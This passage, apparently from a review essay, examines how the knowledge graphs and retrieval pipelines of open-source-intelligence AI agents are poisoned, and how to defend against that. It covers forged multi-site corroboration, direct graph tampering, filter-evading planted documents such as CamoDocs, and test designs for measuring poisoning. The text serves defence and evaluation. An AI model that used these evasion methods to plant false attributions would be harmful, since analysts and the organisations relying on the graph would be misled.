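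A forger can remove most of these signs. A language model can rewrite one claim in several styles, and the forger can publish the versions on unrelated sites over several weeks, each with its own invented evidence and no link to the others. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAGSentinel* that attackers can write false documents that agree with one another and closely resemble genuine ones.

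The likelihood ratio also falls when someone is trying to deceive. A forger who wants Group B blamed will publish the three posts whether or not B controls S. The posts are then about equally likely in both cases, so the ratio is close to one and they barely change the odds. Agreement is therefore strong evidence only when it comes from sources that an attacker would struggle to imitate or influence, such as companies that each observed the server themselves.

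Waiting for corroboration also excludes true facts. Every row in the invented graph rests on a single report, so a rule requiring two independent sources would have excluded the three true facts along with the false attribution. The loss would be greatest for recently discovered servers, because a second team has had little time to write about them.

### Protecting the stored graph

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend read-only database access for the agent as the first line of defence, which can stop an attacker who tries to change the graph through the agent's connection. Neo4j, the database they attacked, already supports read-only roles, so restricting access usually takes one configuration setting. This defence produces no false alarms and does not depend on the model's judgment. It would also stop an attacker who knew about it, because the database rejects any write command sent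 through that connection. An attacker could still change the graph through other routes, including the software that feeds it, an administrator's account or a compromised supplier.

An agent that saves its findings as it works needs some way to write to the graph. Its designers could limit it to proposing new triples, and have a separate program store only those that have a source and do not overwrite existing values. This would prevent the agent from silently changing the operator field of S, but it would not keep out the forum post's claim, which the agent would propose with the required source.

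**Signed records** would reveal changes that bypass that program. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose giving each entry a signed hash, a short code calculated from the entry's current content and the event that created or last changed it. If someone changes the operator of S from Group A to Group B directly in the database, the code no longer matches and the agent can treat the entry as unverified. The team has not built or tested this design. In OSINT, a valid signature would prove only that the normal software stored the claim, so a triple extracted from the false post would also have a valid signature.

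In one trial, agents given **earlier versions** of the graph noticed that a planted function had not existed before the attack and flagged it as suspicious. In another, earlier versions did not help with altered properties, which the models took for ordinary updates. Planted entries may be harder to detect this way in OSINT graphs, because new entities are added every day and a recent entry looks normal.

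**A log of all writes** lets people look for unusual changes. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest watching for nodes created in an interactive session instead of a scheduled import, edits to sensitive fields outside the normal procedure, and activity at odd hours or from unusual accounts. They also suggest checking whether a change in the graph has a counterpart in another system. A security fix, for example, should have a matching change in the source code. For S, the counterpart would be a new report that explains why the operator changed. The team did not test any of these checks, and by the time someone finds an attack in the log, the agent may already have used the false data.

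| Measure | False post collected normally | False row written directly | Operator of S altered directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only connection | Not stopped | Stopped on that connection | Stopped on that connection |
| Signed records (untested) | Not detected | Detectable | Detectable |
| Snapshots shown to the agent | Looks like normal growth | New nodes flagged in a trial | Accepted in a trial |
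| Log of writes (untested) | Looks like a normal import | Detectable later | Detectable later |

Quarantine would cover the first column as well. The software would keep a new fact out of the graph that agents query until a second source or an analyst had confirmed it. It could quarantine only facts that contradict an existing row, which would hold back (Group B, controls, S) without delaying most other information. That rule would miss a false claim about a server with no recorded operator, and it would delay reports of every genuine change of ownership. The old fact would also have to stay in use while the new one waited. Otherwise, Group A could suspend its own attribution by publishing any claim that contradicted it.

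Rollback repairs the graph once someone discovers the falsehood. Restoring an old copy is simple but wasteful. If an agent stores 1,000 facts a week, 2% of them false, and the operator discovers a planted fact after six weeks, returning to the last clean copy discards 6,000 facts, of which 5,880 are true. Deleting only the planted fact and everything derived from it would keep the rest, but this is possible only if there is a record of which facts each derived fact came from. That record is missing from the entity descriptions LightRAG writes and from many of the conclusions an agent keeps in its memory. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did not test quarantine or rollback, so there is no measured delay or recovery rate to compare with these estimates.

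### Questions that take several steps

An agent that answers from a graph could check each fact on a path before relying on the path, but the check's errors would compound with each step, just as errors in the facts do. If a check were as accurate as the Reddit classifier, accepting 69% of correct facts and 26% of false ones, and its errors were independent, only a third of correct three-step paths would pass all three checks. About one in eight paths with a single false step would also pass. A check that seems adequate for single facts can therefore leave an agent unable to answer the questions the graph is meant to answer.

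Another approach is to train the model to cope with a partly corrupted graph. In the conference poster *DMI-RAG*, Fei, Fei and colleagues consider an attacker who can alter up to a fixed share of a graph's edges by adding false ones, deleting true ones or changing the relation. In their account, a changed relation misleads the model about what a fact means, while a missing or extra edge breaks the chain of facts needed for an answer.

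Their training uses a separate method for each. The first, direct preference optimisation, shows the model pairs of answers to the same question, one based on the clean graph and one on a corrupted version, and adjusts it to prefer the first. The second, graph contrastive learning, works on the numerical representation of the part of the graph that the system retrieved. It moves this representation closer to those of harmlessly altered copies and further from those of maliciously altered ones. The model trains to minimise

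L = L_task + λ₁ L_DPO + λ₂ L_GCL + β KL

L_task is the loss on the question-answering task, L_DPO and L_GCL are the losses for the two methods, and KL is a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The constants λ₁, λ₂ and β set the weights.

Two helper models supply the examples. One makes harmless changes, such as dropping an edge that the answer does not need. The other learns to make plausible but damaging changes, and has to make them harder to resist as the main model improves.

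The team injected errors into a large graph drawn from Wikidata and tested a small language model, Qwen-7B, on questions that require several facts. They measured exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. Loss is the relative drop in exact match under noise. At 30% noise, DMI-RAG's exact match fell from 46.2% to 39.8%, a loss of 13.9%.

| Method | Correct, clean graph | Correct, 30% noise | Loss |
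|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.2% | 19.5% | 49.0% |
| RobustRAG | 41.7% | 28.9% | 30.7% |
| ATM, adversarial training on text | 43.1% | 30.2% | 29.9% |
| DMI-RAG | 46.2% | 39.8% | 13.9% |

With 10% noise, DMI-RAG's performance fell by 4.2%, while that of ATM, the best of the other methods, fell by 12.3%. DMI-RAG also answered more questions correctly on the clean graph. It needs 3.5 times as much training as ordinary fine-tuning, with three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 data-centre graphics cards. Answers take 38% longer, which the poster describes as negligible. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an operator who rents a closed model could not use it.

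Most of the gain seems to come from training on increasingly hard examples. Accuracy fell by 8.3 percentage points without that progression, by 4.0 points without the preference training, and by 2.2 points without the graph method.

This test provides little evidence about a single targeted falsehood. Errors spread over 30% of a graph remove many of the facts that a question needs, whereas the forger in the invented case changes one row and leaves the rest intact. A model could do well with the noisy graph by relying on other facts or on its training, but neither would reveal who controls a new server.

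Fei and colleagues also describe three attackers with full knowledge of the method and report that all three failed. They give a "detection rate" of 100% for one attacker without explaining what the system detects, and they give no accuracy figures for any of the three. Across all runs, the system detected the informed attacks at least as often as random errors. The attacks therefore look weak, because an informed attacker could always make random changes instead.

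### Guarantees for a limited number of poisoned documents

A few defences for ordinary RAG have mathematically proven guarantees. Within stated limits, these hold whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows the defence.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. A poisoned passage can then influence only the answer from its own group.

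A simple vote can guarantee a correct answer when an attacker replaces only a few passages. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about server S and answers from each one separately. Eight answers correctly name Group A, one names Group B and one is useless. Each passage the attacker replaces can move at most one vote from A to B. After three replacements A still leads by 5 to 4, so the correct answer is certain to survive any three, but a fourth can put B ahead by 5 to 4. RobustRAG needs more elaborate ways of combining answers because a model may word the same answer differently, for example as "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha".

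The separation can prevent a model from answering questions that need several facts. To find out who uses the Bracken malware through its link to server S, a model needs the report that connects Bracken to S and the report that connects S to a threat group. If these reports are in different groups of passages, no single answer can contain the conclusion. Each group of passages also requires its own call to the model.

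*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also starts with a separate answer from each document, but uses these answers to choose documents. A second model estimates the probability that each pair of answers is contradictory, and the system treats any value above 0.5 as a contradiction. It then looks for a set of documents without contradictions, preferring those the search engine ranked higher, and the language model answers from that set. Ten documents require ten extra answers and 45 comparisons. If documents 1, 3 and 4 name Group A while 2 and 5 name Group B, the system keeps 1, 3 and 4.

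Such a comparison could miss KEPo's invented histories, because they do not contradict the older reports. Preferring highly ranked pages also helps only if an attacker cannot get pages ranked highly.

Other methods prove properties of the documents instead of the answer. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the retrieved passages so that poisoned ones can shift their overall meaning only to a limited extent. Its stated aim is to minimise attack success while keeping accuracy above a level the user chooses. A small shift can still do harm, because replacing "Group A" with "Group B" barely changes a passage's meaning as software measures it. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) works at the retrieval stage, and its condition for robustness also depends on the number of poisoned documents.

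RAGSentinel, a method by Quan and colleagues, looks for documents that push a model in an unusual direction. A separate open model, the encoder, converts the question alone into a vector h₀, and the question with each document i into a vector hᵢ. The difference hᵢ − h₀ represents the effect of that document. The method ignores dimensions that barely change, limits unusually large differences, and subtracts the average difference across documents, which mostly reflects their shared topic.

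The system then finds the geometric median of what remains, the point with the smallest total distance to the others. A few outliers barely move this point. For the numbers 1, 1, 1, 10 and 10, the average is 4.6, but the median is 1. The system gives a high distance score to documents that point in a different direction from the median or have few close neighbours, and passes the others to the language model.

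The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned.
- The genuine documents produce similar differences that do not cancel each other out.
- Every poisoned document is at least a fixed distance γ from every genuine one.

If the assumptions hold closely enough, the method returns a set of documents with no poison in it. This result depends mostly on the last assumption. Quan and colleagues write in their introduction that a false claim leaves a geometric trace which no rewording can erase, but they later concede that not every false document has to be separate from the true ones. The method also measures disagreement with the majority rather than falsehood, so if four of five documents repeated the forger's claim about S, it would discard the accurate one.

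According to the paper's formulas, the system always keeps half of the documents, rounded up. It first applies an adjustable limit on the distance score, but this never removes a document that the final cut would keep. If two of ten documents are poisoned, it discards at least three genuine ones, and if none are poisoned, it discards five. Quan and colleagues report that accuracy stays close to that of undefended RAG on three standard question sets. Those questions have well-known answers that many documents repeat. In intelligence work, however, the document that differs from the others may be the only one with new information.

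The tests of RAGSentinel included three attacks by someone who knew every step of the method but had no access to the encoder, and RAGSentinel still outperformed other defences. It also worked about equally well with different encoders. This is convenient for the operator, but it suggests that an attacker might practise successfully against any open encoder without knowing which one the operator uses.

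An honest majority is harder to find in open sources than in a benchmark. If there are one accurate report and five false posts about a new server, no guarantee of this kind applies. The guarantees also apply only to the documents retrieved for one question, not to the rows of a graph. A direct query about S returns one row for Group A and one for Group B, so neither has a majority.

Attackers have begun to design texts to evade filters that group similar documents. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) leave the target question out of their planted documents because including it makes them easy to spot. They also mix pieces of false and harmless text and replace some words so that the documents' vectors do not form a cluster. The attack succeeded 61.8% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Jung and colleagues found that TrustRAG, a defence that removes clusters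 of documents, could lower the success rate, but only with a substantial drop in usefulness on questions that a model cannot answer without the retrieved text. Most questions about a new server also require retrieved text.

### Second opinions on the answer

Once a false row reaches the model, the remaining defences have to make the model treat it as unreliable. *Oracle Poisoning* tested several such defences on the planted claim that a function was safe from SQL injection.

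Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that warnings in the system prompt, an operator's standing instructions to a model, had no measurable effect. They told models to verify all tool responses independently and to treat outside data as possibly compromised. The models mentioned these instructions in their reasoning but still accepted the planted records. Similar instructions reduced errors among the deep-research agents that Zhu and colleagues tested, but those agents could search for other evidence.

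The team then had the model review its own answer in a second round. In the blind version, they asked only whether any of the evidence might be unreliable, while in the named version they asked whether an attacker could have inserted the particular function they had planted. In a separate trial, they gave the agent a tool that searched the source code and found no such function.

| Trial | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
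|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review, false claims flagged | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Blind review, true claims flagged | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Named review, false claims caught | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Contradicting tool, false claim still accepted | 0 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The blind review flagged true and false claims equally often. In terms of the corroboration calculation, its warning has a likelihood ratio of one, so it is not evidence that a claim is false. An operator who acted on it would discard most true answers along with the false ones.

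The named review looks far better, but the paper doesn't report how often it rejected true claims. A model that rejected whatever its prompt told it to doubt would also have caught nearly every false claim. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues mention another possible flaw. The test tool returned the same data for every query, and a model prompted to be suspicious might have detected this. When the prompt contained the data as text, the named review caught only 43% of false claims with GPT-5-mini and 27% with Gemini. It also requires someone to know which entry to suspect. Each review adds at least one model response per question.

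The contradicting tool reduced acceptance from 100% to between 0% and 25%, and most answers pointed out the conflict or rejected the graph's claim. Zero acceptances in ten runs is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 31%. The scoring also differed from the main experiment, where mixed answers could count as acceptance. Four of Claude's ten answers here were mixed and none counted as acceptance, so its rate could be as high as 40% by the earlier standard.

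The team did not test an attacker who knew about the second tool. They argue that such an attacker would also have to plant matching source code, which normally has to pass review by other programmers. Most open sources have no comparable review. For server S, the second tool might search a malware-scanning service or another collection of reports, and the forger may be able to submit false material to those too.

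## What must be shown before deployment

In their July 2026 review, Palmieri and colleagues recommend a co-pilot model, in which language models collect and sort open-source material while analysts keep responsibility for verification, reports and decisions. They consider this the most defensible design on current evidence. It works only if analysts catch the agent's mistakes, and none of the studies of OSINT agents in the review measured how often they do.

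### How the review chose its studies

The team started with a collection of papers sorted into twelve thematic folders and added others by following citations. They published a search string only to describe the scope and did not report the number of hits per database. One person selected and coded every study, so the review has no measure of agreement between readers. Palmieri and colleagues acknowledge all this and accept that someone repeating the search might find a different set of papers.

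The total of 74 studies also overstates how much evidence the review has about OSINT.

| Subject | Studies |
|---|---|
| Language models or agents in OSINT and related investigations | 37 |
| Methods that might transfer to OSINT | 11 |
| Background on language models | 8 |
| Unrelated fields, such as quantum computing and surgery | 14 |
| Excluded or peripheral | 4 |

Only the 48 studies in the first two rows received full coding. They still include two that had been in the wrong folder, one on a tool that writes software documentation and one on vehicle security.

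The review's main warning is that researchers have tested OSINT agents only under benign conditions, in which every input is assumed to be genuine. The review bases this on four papers. One describes the Tsinghua agent, for which there are no performance figures, and another, which the review calls its central paper, shares three authors with the review. The warning is still credible. Zhu and colleagues, among others, have planted false documents for research agents to find, but no experiment described so far tested a complete OSINT agent that builds a graph from public sources and then reasons from it.

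Palmieri and colleagues also propose a five-layer safeguard framework, with each layer linked to the studies that motivated it. They describe it as a synthesis of scattered proposals and found no study that implements all five. More generally, they call for answers grounded in stored knowledge, provenance records, careful evaluation and structured human oversight. A developer could use the framework to look for missing safeguards, but there is no evidence yet on how well the layers work together.

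### What a 4% hallucination rate covers

More than 20 of the studies name hallucination as a concern, but only one, a 2025 bachelor's thesis by Allam, measured it in an OSINT system. The system combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a purpose-built collection of documents. According to Palmieri and colleagues, it had a hallucination rate of 4%, with 92% factual accuracy and 96% citation accuracy, and failed to complete 11% of its tasks. The documents were private and curated, so nobody else can repeat the test. The review's comparison of evaluations does not give the number of questions, which is needed to calculate a margin of error.

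The review defines the hallucination rate as the share of assertions in the final output that are fabricated or unsupported. If the rate is 4% and errors are independent, a report with 20 assertions has a 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56% chance of containing at least one hallucinated assertion.

The definition has a more serious gap for poisoning. Suppose an agent reads the forum post about server S, reports that Group B controls the server, and cites the post. The citation is accurate, so the assertion would not count as a hallucination. A badly poisoned system could therefore have a hallucination rate of zero. A developer should report two rates, one for assertions that no source supports and another for false assertions that a source supports.

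### A test based on analysts' daily work

Palmieri and colleagues rely on *CyberThreat-Eval* for their claim that good scores on knowledge tests do not show readiness for real work. On one multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, GPT-4o scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%. *CyberThreat-Eval* instead uses material from the workflow of Microsoft's threat-intelligence analysts, who choose which articles deserve attention, search for more information, and then draft a report.

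| Task | Material | Results across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject an article | 488 articles | Found 91–100% of relevant articles, but only 27–40% of accepted articles were relevant |
| Find more pages about an incident | 55 starting articles | 0.2 to 3.5 pages with new information per incident |
| Extract technical indicators, such as server addresses | 1,310 indicators | 69–88% of extracted indicators were correct |
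| Identify the attackers' techniques | 1,565 techniques | 18–35% of the techniques named were correct, and 14–23% of the real ones were found |

The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and two fine-tuned models, based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All are now old, so current models may do much better.

GPT-4o's first-stage results correspond to an F1 score of only about 0.53, although the review describes them as adequate and consistent with the 0.94 from the earlier test on tweets. The model could still be useful as a filter. The published percentages fit a set in which GPT-4o kept 98 of 99 relevant articles, along with 175 irrelevant ones. Analysts could have skipped the other 215 articles and missed only one relevant article.

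Models also wrote short accounts of who was behind an attack and how it happened. On a scale from 1 to 5, their accuracy was 1.5 to 3.7 on who was behind it and 3.5 to 4.6 on how it happened. Attribution, the kind of claim at issue for server S, was the harder task. GPT-4o gave these scores, although Palmieri and colleagues say analysts did. Experts had helped refine GPT-4o's instructions on about 100 articles.

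The benchmark contains no planted falsehoods, and one of its measures could reward them. In the search task, a language model decides whether each page adds new information, without checking whether that information is true. A page with the false claim that Group B controls S would count as a success.

Microsoft's Threat Research Agent checks technical details against outside sources such as VirusTotal and gives the draft to experts. According to the text of *CyberThreat-Eval*, this raised the precision of extracted indicators by 26 percentage points, but the paper's table shows gains of 2 to 5 points. The larger figure may have a misplaced decimal point, since GPT-4o gained 2.6 points. Checks against outside sources can catch errors like one in the paper, where a model mistook a code change's identifier for a malicious file's fingerprint. They help less with attribution, which has no such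 reference source.

### Whether analysts would catch the errors

Palmieri and colleagues credit Mukhopadhyay and Luther with the clearest proposal for human checkpoints, where a person confirms or overrides the agent's decision before work continues. Mukhopadhyay and Luther did not test whether people caught errors at those points. Luther also worked on *OSINT Clinic*, in which six students helped design AI features for joint investigations. In a pilot with three small businesses, AI streamlined the work but raised privacy concerns, and progress was hard to monitor.

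In the Threat Research Agent, experts review a draft with citations and supporting evidence, correct it and suggest further research. The system uses their feedback to improve later drafts, so an analyst who approves a false claim may also teach the system to accept similar ones.

The share of planted errors that analysts catch in an OSINT agent's work is still unknown. In the test by Ranade and colleagues, ten professionals failed to tell fake threat reports from real ones, but they had no search engine and were not supervising an agent. The review treats this result as strong evidence that human oversight fails, but elsewhere describes tests of that size as underpowered.

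Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, offers indirect evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which university students doing a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Analysts would probably also correct fewer errors if they could approve a suggestion with a button but had to fill in a long form to correct it.

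Experts may be less prone to automation bias than the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point also followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public.

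The identification tasks in that comparison were easy enough for people to see the AI's mistake. The row (Group B, controls, S) looks just like a correct one. An experienced analyst would have to open the sources to find the problem, and might need a source the agent had not collected.

Analysts also need to know how language models fail. Palmieri and colleagues cite a study of ten security professionals in which the median rating was 4 out of 5 for experience with threat intelligence but only 2 out of 5 for familiarity with language models.

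Reviewers also have limited time. If an agent adds 1,000 facts a week and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes about 33 hours, most of one person's working week. If 2% of the facts are false and the reviewer catches half of those, ten false facts still enter the graph every week. An operator may do better to spend that time on the few facts that would change a decision.

The catch rate is not difficult to measure. Testers could insert known errors into an agent's drafts, give the drafts to analysts under normal deadlines, and remove the errors before anyone uses the reports. They should count both the false claims that analysts approve and the true claims that they reject. Palmieri and colleagues ask for at least 30 participants, but the number of planted errors also matters. If 30 analysts each review ten planted errors, they produce 300 judgments, which are not fully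 independent because some analysts are more careful than others.

### Official rules and voluntary frameworks

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems once the duties for such systems take effect. Article 14 will also oblige providers to make overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that providers may treat this as a duty only to display a notice, and that people who have been warned may start to reject correct output. A notice would also do little about the false row for S, because it gives the analyst no new evidence.

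Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires measures against data poisoning, but defines it as manipulation of the data used to train a model. That definition does not cover a corrupted knowledge graph, which leaves the training data untouched. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover many of the agencies that use OSINT.

Voluntary frameworks address the problem more directly. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the security organisation OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications. According to Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, the OWASP list treats excessive agency and inadequate access control as systemic risks. Both apply to an agent with unnecessary write access to its graph. They also write that ATLAS covers training-data poisoning but does not yet distinguish it from poisoning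 of the data an agent queries while running. MITRE updates the catalogue, so a developer should check the current version.

Neither framework is law, though a customer can require compliance in a contract. A compliant system would still need a test of how often it lets false claims through.

### A test with known answers

Testers need to know every true fact in advance. They could invent criminal groups, servers and malware, write a history for each, and generate company reports, forum posts and database records from those histories. A model could not answer questions about them from its training. Invented material may be tidier than real sources, so the test should also include some past cases, more recent than the model's training data, in which a court or a police seizure later settled who ran a server.

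Contamination tests should start with no false items and raise their share in steps, for example to 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The run at zero measures the errors the system itself makes during extraction and merging. Finding the share at which answers begin to deteriorate is more useful than testing at one supposedly realistic share, because the 9% figure for OSINT tweets is unreliable.

The same number of false posts can have very different effects depending on how they are related, so each rate needs several versions.

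| Ten false posts | What the test reveals |
|---|---|
| Ten authors each misattribute a different server | How well the system handles ordinary mistakes |
| One author misattributes S, and nine others copy the post | Whether the system counts copies as confirmation |
| One forger names Group B as the controller of S in ten rewritten posts on different sites | Whether the system can be fooled by false agreement |

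**Entry points.** Testers should publish posts on the artificial web and let the agent find them, so that the result reflects how likely it is to collect them. To test extraction, they can word accurate reports in ways that the software might misread. They should use an insider's access to add rows to the stored graph, delete true ones and change existing values. To test memory, they can send messages from an ordinary account or leave in place a conclusion that the agent drew from a false post that an operator has since deleted.

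For each falsehood tested, evaluators should record whether the system collected, stored and retrieved it, and whether it appeared in the answer. Otherwise, a low rate of falsehoods in answers could hide many others in the graph that nobody has asked about yet.

A separate team should attack the system after receiving a full description of its defences and a copy to practise on. The final test should use new cases, so that the result does not depend on quirks of the practice material. The developer should publish how much time and how many attempts the team had, since an attack prepared in a day is a much weaker test than one prepared over a month.

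**Repeated collection.** The system should run through many rounds of collection, because one false fact can lead an agent to store others. Testers can estimate this effect by running two copies of the system on the same sources and planting false facts in only one. In the simple model of error growth described earlier, each false fact leads to b new ones per round and operators remove a share c. The number of extra false facts in the poisoned copy, D, then changes by a constant factor:

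D_{t+1} = (1 − c + b) × D_t

If testers plant 50 false facts in one copy of the graph and four weeks later find 60 more false facts there than in an unseeded copy, the excess has grown by a factor of (60/50)^(1/4) ≈ 1.047 a week. The falsehoods are spreading faster than operators remove them. If the records show that operators removed 5% a week, each false fact must have led to about 0.097 new ones a week. Agents behave differently from run to run, so testers would need several pairs of copies to separate this effect from chance.

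The results should include at least these measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| False acceptance | Share of collected false claims that the system stores or reports as true |
| Wrongly rejected truths | Share of collected true claims that the system rejects or still holds back at the deadline |
| Detection time | Time from storing a false fact to flagging it |
| Recovery | Share of the false fact's copies and consequences removed, and share of true facts lost in the process |

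Detection times must account for falsehoods that nobody finds. Suppose testers plant ten falsehoods, and operators find six of them after 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 8 days but miss the other four in a 30-day test. The six took 3.5 days on average, but the median for all ten is 6.5 days, and the four longest times are unknown.

### How many runs are enough

A developer may report that an attack failed in all 30 test runs. As with the 30 acceptances out of 30 discussed earlier, this leaves room for a different true rate. After n runs without a success, the upper 95% limit on the attack's success rate is the value at which so many failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

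p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all 30 test runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is 9.5%, so it could still work almost one time in ten. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 runs without a success, or 473 runs in total if the attack succeeds once. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues report two-sided intervals, which are slightly stricter and require 368 runs without a success to get below 1%.

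The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Thirty runs on each of ten servers make 300 runs, but if the system resists an attack because of something particular to one server, it will probably resist all 30 times on that server. Statisticians estimate the effective number of runs by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per server and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same server. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs provide only as much information as about 19 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 14%. Testing 300 different servers once each would be far more informative.

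A full test would also take about 18,000 runs, with 300 for each of the 60 combinations of four entry points, three patterns of falsehood and five contamination rates above zero. A developer could use fewer runs for most combinations and keep the large samples for those where a failure would do the most harm.

Even a very large test sample covers only the attacks that the testers tried. A real attacker looks for the attack that works best, and may be able to repeat it many times with little effort. An attack with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Test results also apply only to the version of the system tested, so a new model, source or extraction prompt calls for another test.

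### Triage, reporting and automatic action

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes three positions for a human supervisor. A person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop monitors the system and steps in when something goes wrong, and a person *over* the loop sets the goals and reviews overall performance. The right position depends on what happens when the agent makes a mistake.

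When an agent only triages articles, accepting a false one wastes some of an analyst's reading time. Wrongly rejecting a true one is worse, because nobody may ever see it. GPT-4o rejected one of 99 relevant articles in *CyberThreat-Eval*, but with a sample that small, its true miss rate could be nearly 5%. A human supervisor could check a random sample of the rejected articles each month. The developer should also test what happens when an attacker floods the agent with irrelevant articles. At the rate GPT-4o accepted them, publishing 1,000 could add about 450 to the analysts' queue.

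**Reporting.** A false attribution in a report can mislead people who never see the graph, so an analyst should open the source of each important claim before approving it. When evidence conflicts, the system should present it in the draft instead of silently choosing one version. For server S, the draft could state that a company report names Group A and an anonymous forum post names Group B. The system should keep a copy of every cited page, because pages change and disappear. Palmieri and colleagues found no study that saved such copies, and none with provenance records good enough for a court. Before deployment, the developer should measure how many planted errors remain in reports that analysts have approved.

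The standard should be highest when the agent can act without waiting for a person, for example by blocking a server. Someone could plant a claim that a hospital's server controls Bracken, and an agent that acted on it would cut off the hospital. Suppose checking a proposed block costs $20, a wrongful block costs $10,000, and the reviewer would catch every mistake. Skipping the check saves money only if fewer than 0.2% of blocks are wrong. It takes about 1,500 independent attack runs without a success to show that the error rate is that low for a server that someone is determined to misrepresent.

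An agent that is allowed to block servers should also need evidence that a forger cannot create by publishing text, such as records from the operator's own network showing that infected computers contact the server. These records are not conclusive, because attackers can make malware contact innocent servers too. Blocks should therefore expire after a few hours unless a person confirms them.

Adding a fact to a graph that other organisations use is also an automatic action, even though nothing visible happens. Those organisations' agents may copy the fact before anyone corrects it, and the operator of the original graph cannot delete their copies.
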